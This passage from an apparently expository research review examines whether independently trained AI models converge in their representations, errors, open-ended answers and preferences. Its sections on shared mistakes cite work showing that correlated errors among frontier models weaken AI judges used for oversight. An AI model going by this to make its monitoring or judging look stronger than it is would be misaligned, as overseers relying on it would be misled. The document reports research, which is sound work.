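The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbor overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger sets of inputs unless $k$ grows in proportion, and concluded that the networks share only coarse structure. In Shi and colleagues' measurements with $k=10$, the typical overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times to about 14 times the chance level. In a larger set, an input's ten nearest neighbors resemble it more closely, so two networks must agree on finer distinctions to pick the same ones. They might agree that a photo of a terrier belongs with other dogs and still disagree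 about which of a thousand terriers it most resembles.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a measure compares relationships or distances matters more than whether it is local or global. They connect all inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the smallest total link length, and count the links two models share. This overlap also grows with ability after calibration, but it weakens when the lengths of the links must match. They conclude that global relationships converge too. However, a spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88 percent of those the models share, so most of the apparently global agreement is local.

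### What the networks might share

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why neighbors might agree when distances don't. They model a representation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute of the object, plus noise. The attributes belong to the object, so they are the same for every network, but the weights and directions depend on the network.

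Suppose each object has ten attributes, and a dog shares eight with a wolf and one with a bus. With equal weights and no noise, the dog's similarity is 0.8 to the wolf and 0.1 to the bus. If different weights can change each number by up to half, the wolf's similarity lies between 0.4 and 1 and the bus's between 0.05 and 0.15. Every network then places the dog nearer to the wolf than to the bus, but the distances vary between networks. Bangachev and colleagues extracted attribute-like features from many networks and found, in line with this model, that these features often agreed more closely than the full representations did.

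Networks could also rank all distances in the same order but stretch them differently. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs of vision and language models. Beyond what a linear adjustment explained, the best order-preserving stretch typically explained at most about 0.1% of the difference between the two sets of distances. The models therefore disagree about which pairs of inputs are closer, as well as by how much.

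Learning to predict the same events can make networks more alike. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what a simulated robot or object would do next. The predictors all had the same design, but each received its images through a different fixed vision network. Early in training, the predictors' similarity to a reference model usually fell below that of the vision networks, then often rose again, so it wasn't simply carried over from the vision networks. The predictor that used a ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed the least similar. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the ResNet version was also much worse at planning. It succeeded on 26 percent of trials in one pushing task, compared with 90 percent for the reference model, so poor visual information might explain its low similarity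 instead.

### Translating without a dictionary

A similarity score needs matched inputs, such as an image and its caption. A more demanding test is to translate one network's representations into another's without matched examples. This is possible only if the two sets of representations, viewed as clouds of points, are similar enough to be aligned by shape alone.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, which represent whole passages as single points. They took a million passages for one embedding model and a different million for another, and trained a translator to meet three requirements. A second network must be unable to distinguish translated points from genuine ones. Translating a point into the other model's space and back must return it to where it started. The translation must also preserve the inner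 products between points.

To test the translator, they embedded 65,536 other texts with both models, split them into batches of 8,192, and checked whether each translated point was closer to the right target than to any other in its batch. Between models built on different underlying networks, 82 to 100 percent of texts matched with translation and almost none matched without it. Three of the models are built on the same network, BERT, and nearly every text matched between them without translation, so only the pairs built on different networks are informative.

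The method worked less well further from its training data. On medical records, accuracy between models with different ancestors ranged from 1 to 60 percent. For CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, it ranged from zero to 72 percent. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to train several translators for a pair of models and keep the best. Their success is compatible with weak CKA trends between vision and language models, because they mostly compared text models with each other and their translator could transform the space nonlinearly.

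### When translation must be possible

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study how agents form concepts, ask in *Natural Latents* (2025) when translation is guaranteed. They consider two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They divide the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assume two conditions.

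- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the first agent's latent.
- **Mediation.** The second agent's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know its value.

The first agent's latent is then a function of the second agent's. The first latent can be computed from either $X_1$ or $X_2$. Once the value of the second latent is fixed, the two results are independent but always equal, which is possible only if they are constant. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both conditions, so two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. They also prove that this result holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

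For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 25 or a 75 percent chance of landing heads, and we observe two batches of 1,000 tosses. Either batch alone reveals the bias almost perfectly, and the batches are independent once we know the bias. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent, so any agent whose latent explains the correlation between the batches must be able to express the bias.

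With only one toss in each batch, redundancy fails, because a single toss provides little evidence about the bias. Another agent could then assign probability 1/8 to the coin always landing tails, 3/4 to it being fair and 1/8 to it always landing heads. Both agents give two heads a probability of 5/16 and agree on the probability of every other outcome, but neither agent's latent is a function of the other's.

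Redundancy depends largely on the world. A tree's leaves and bark both indicate its species, so capable learners have good reason to share the concept of species. But the theorem doesn't settle whether neural networks learn the same representations, because finite training data don't force them to make the same predictions on other inputs, and their activations need not act like a Bayesian agent's latent. The theorem also doesn't imply high CKA, since two latents can determine each other even when the distances between inputs are very different in each.

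### The world or the training set?

Networks could resemble each other because they model the same world, learned from the same web pages, or were built alike. Two networks trained on the same false encyclopedia would learn the same errors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) adds a philosophical version of this problem, taken from Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs and also to horses in poor light. Even if two networks shared that state exactly, we couldn't tell from their similarity whether it represents only dogs or both dogs and badly lit horses.

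Comparing trained networks with untrained ones separates the effect of learning from that of architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) makes this comparison for two small language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. CKA between their middle layers was about 0.8 with random parameters and below 0.02 after training, probably because a few very large activations dominate the measure in trained networks. Neighbor overlap rose with training, from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Most of the agreement on neighbors therefore came from learning, while CKA was high without it. Among four trained models from different developers, the three that read text only from left to right had higher CKA with each other than with FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. Neighbor overlap did not follow this pattern.

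Networks can also be compared with brains, which nobody engineered. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they support convergence, since larger language models generally predict brain activity better. But when one of those studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so their resemblance to human brains could come from that text rather than directly from the world. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that all kinds of networks converge toward the structure of language. If so, they share a human way of describing the world, which other data might not contain.

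Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text embedding models agree more closely on common words than on rare ones. The disagreement is roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would be, so it is about half as large for a word that appears four times as often. This suggests that more data would bring networks closer together, but they could be converging on facts about the world or on the habits of the people who write about it.

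Networks with the same data and architecture can still learn different representations. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. If one network stretches its compressed code, the part that reconstructs the input can undo the stretch, so both versions fit the data equally well. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size met the standard for agreement on either neighbors or CKA. With weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, pairs agreed reliably once there were at least 4,096 examples. Shi and colleagues also trained image networks with two different objectives on 500,000 images, and all 64 pairs disagreed even about neighbors.

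A cleaner experiment would train networks of several designs in two simulated worlds with different regularities, each network on its own sample of data. If the world causes the convergence, networks of different designs trained in the same world should resemble each other more than networks of the same design trained in different worlds. Li and colleagues used five simulated environments and several vision networks but compared the predictors only within each environment.

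## Do independently trained models make the same errors and choices?

Two networks could represent every input identically and still be different agents. Suppose two chess networks differ only in their last layer, so that one picks the move most likely to win and the other picks the move most likely to lose. Their earlier layers would still get a perfect similarity score. Even two systems with the same goal could follow different decision rules and choose differently in Newcomb's problem. To find out whether trained models are becoming the same agent, researchers therefore have to compare what the models do.

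### Similar representations, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and included 14 of them in the main analysis. The models answered 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Usama and Chang used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similar the models' activations were just before each answer.

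The models' internal representations were more similar on questions that most of the models got wrong. CKA averaged 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models got right, and 0.830 on questions that at least ten got right. CKA between pairs of models was also higher on questions they answered differently (0.951) than on questions they answered alike (0.906). Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways.

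They also conclude that the models reason differently, because CKA fell from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 in later ones. This evidence is weaker because the activations come from before the model has written any reasoning, and the last layers prepare the next word in each model's own vocabulary. Elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, without explaining the difference.

Average CKA was 0.864 for networks with random parameters and 0.612 for trained ones. Neighbor overlap also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435, whereas Cárdenas Piepereit found that it rose. The untrained baseline shows that architecture and shared inputs can produce a high score without any learning. It doesn't establish Usama and Chang's partial conclusion that the similarity left after training is a remnant of the architecture, because trained networks could also be similar because of what they learned.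 Comparing each trained network with its own untrained version would show how much of the original arrangement survives.

### Shared mistakes

Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Pairs drawn from 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

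More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In the regression for the first set, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60 percent of their joint errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, they agree on about 74 percent. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because test writers design wrong options to be tempting. If every model that errs picks one wrong option 80 percent of the time and the other two 10 percent each, two models that both err will match 66 percent of the time even if their choices are otherwise independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose each wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues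 (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. They correct for accuracy but assume that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so their measure doesn't correct for tempting ones.

The pattern holds for more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much independent evidence as

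$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges with independent errors. The three frontier models therefore count as about 1.4 judges.

Errors in the answer key could produce much of this pattern. Suppose 4 percent of the labels are wrong, and each strong model independently misjudges 4 percent of the pairs. The models then appear 92 percent accurate, and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46, because whenever a label is wrong, all the models that judged the pair correctly are marked wrong. With the same faulty key, independent models that score 66 percent have a correlation of only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues used the small models' errors to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation among frontier models hardly changed, but those errors reveal little about which labels are wrong.

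Two other results are harder to attribute to errors in the answer key. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three frontier models matched the labels 71 percent of the time and the small models 65 percent, but the error correlation was 0.60 among the frontier models and 0.29 among the small ones. The frontier models seem to share a standard that differs from the one used for the labels. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found error correlations of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme items. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference.

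Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a group of models can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred on the same question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

### Why models might err together

If each developer's own data and training caused the shared errors, models from the same developer should have much more similar errors than models from different developers. The evidence is mixed. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the activations of 15 open-weight models. The errors in these judgments correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The study of numerical estimates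 found no clear family effect. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). Most of the similarity must come from something developers have in common.

Models may make the same errors because they were trained on the same web text, or because developers trained some of them on other models' outputs. Some models may also be related in ways nobody has disclosed. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two.

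Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, could also make models more alike. Hossain and colleagues tested one form of it by training three small models with reinforcement learning on preference data. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This suggests that preference training alone isn't enough to make models err alike, but such a small experiment can't rule out effects of the much longer post-training that frontier models receive.

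Models' errors can also become more alike as the models become more capable, because good predictors with the same evidence assign similar probabilities. If an event has a 90 percent chance given all available evidence, every good forecaster will expect it and be wrong when it doesn't happen. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human figures come from earlier research, whose questions may have been more or less predictable. Two Solomonoff predictors with different reference machines would also share such errors after enough data. Shared errors are therefore compatible with convergence toward good prediction, but they don't establish it, because models that learned the same misconception would share errors too.

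### Similar answers to open questions

Models can give similar responses even when no correct answer requires them to agree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average embedding similarity between responses from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on synthetic text as possible causes but don't test them.

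For comparison, responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They selected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, so the lowest cross-model average is no higher than one would expect from answers with different ideas.

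Some similarity remains under this test. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 percent of the original study's pairs of responses from the same model exceeded a similarity of 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. Metaphors for time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

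People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models may be reproducing a human habit. Neither study compares models' answers with people's. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small crowdsourced sample for three requests but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of it. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do.

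The similarity also depends on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of classifiable answers to about 35 percent. Since the models can produce other ideas when asked, part of the similarity comes from their default choices. Those defaults could be explained by which ideas are common in human text, and also by post-training that favors safe, familiar answers. Greater capability is a weaker explanation, because a more capable writer has no evident reason to choose the river.

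### Preferences that grow more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and fitted these numbers to the choices using

$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

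where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had more consistent preferences and utilities more similar to one another. They suspect that overlapping training text is the cause, but they didn't vary the text to test this.

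Greater consistency could produce part of this trend. Random choices add noise to the estimated utilities, which makes two models look less alike. If the true correlation between two models' utilities is 0.8, the measured correlation is about 0.4 when noise makes up half the variance in each estimate, and about 0.76 when it makes up 5 percent. More capable models could therefore seem to converge even if their underlying preferences were no more similar than those of less capable models.

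Some agreement is also unsurprising because almost everyone ranks certain outcomes the same way. Mazeika and colleagues ran a better test, using 150 US policy proposals on which people disagree. Most models clustered closely together compared with a range of politicians, whose views a language model simulated. Capability alone doesn't explain why models would agree on disputed policies, so shared training text, imitation and similar post-training are more plausible causes.

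### Do the preferences survive a change of wording?

Critics doubt that such choices reveal stable preferences. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote that sets individual interests against the group's. The models chose one of the options 4.3 percent of the time under one description and 68.8 percent under the other. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that changing the prompt shifted OpenAI models' answers to moral dilemmas by 69 to 100 percentage points.

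*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared how 30 models choose between earlier and later benefits and found that framing can shift choices in opposite directions in different model families. Two models that agree under one wording may therefore disagree under another. If rewording shifted every model equally, their preferences would be harder to identify, but the models would still be alike.

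Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, which removes the effect of order but not the effect of describing the same situation as gains instead of losses. They also found that larger models chose more consistently across variations of the same comparison.

Newer models also choose consistently, but in one study their preferences didn't work as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat texts written for one it ranked low only 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.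 The models were able to write better, since texts written after a direct request to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons with texts from the ordinary prompt.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers start work on whichever task they chose. The models' rankings of ten types of question typically correlated at 0.79. One type was written to match what models produce when left to write freely, and nearly every model ranked it first, which raises the correlation. For professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models showed no agreement.

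The models had similar writing habits but diverged more when they had free time and tools. When asked to write about anything, they produced essays that a language model labeled "contemplative" 84 percent of the time. With web access and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

On the professional tasks, models agreed more with others of similar capability, whether strong or weak. If capability alone made models' preferences converge, we would expect the strong models to agree with each other and the weak ones to differ. The agreement among weak models fits better with developers having trained each generation of models on similar data with similar methods. Wang and colleagues couldn't compare the models with their versions before post-training, so they couldn't determine which stage of training made them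 alike.
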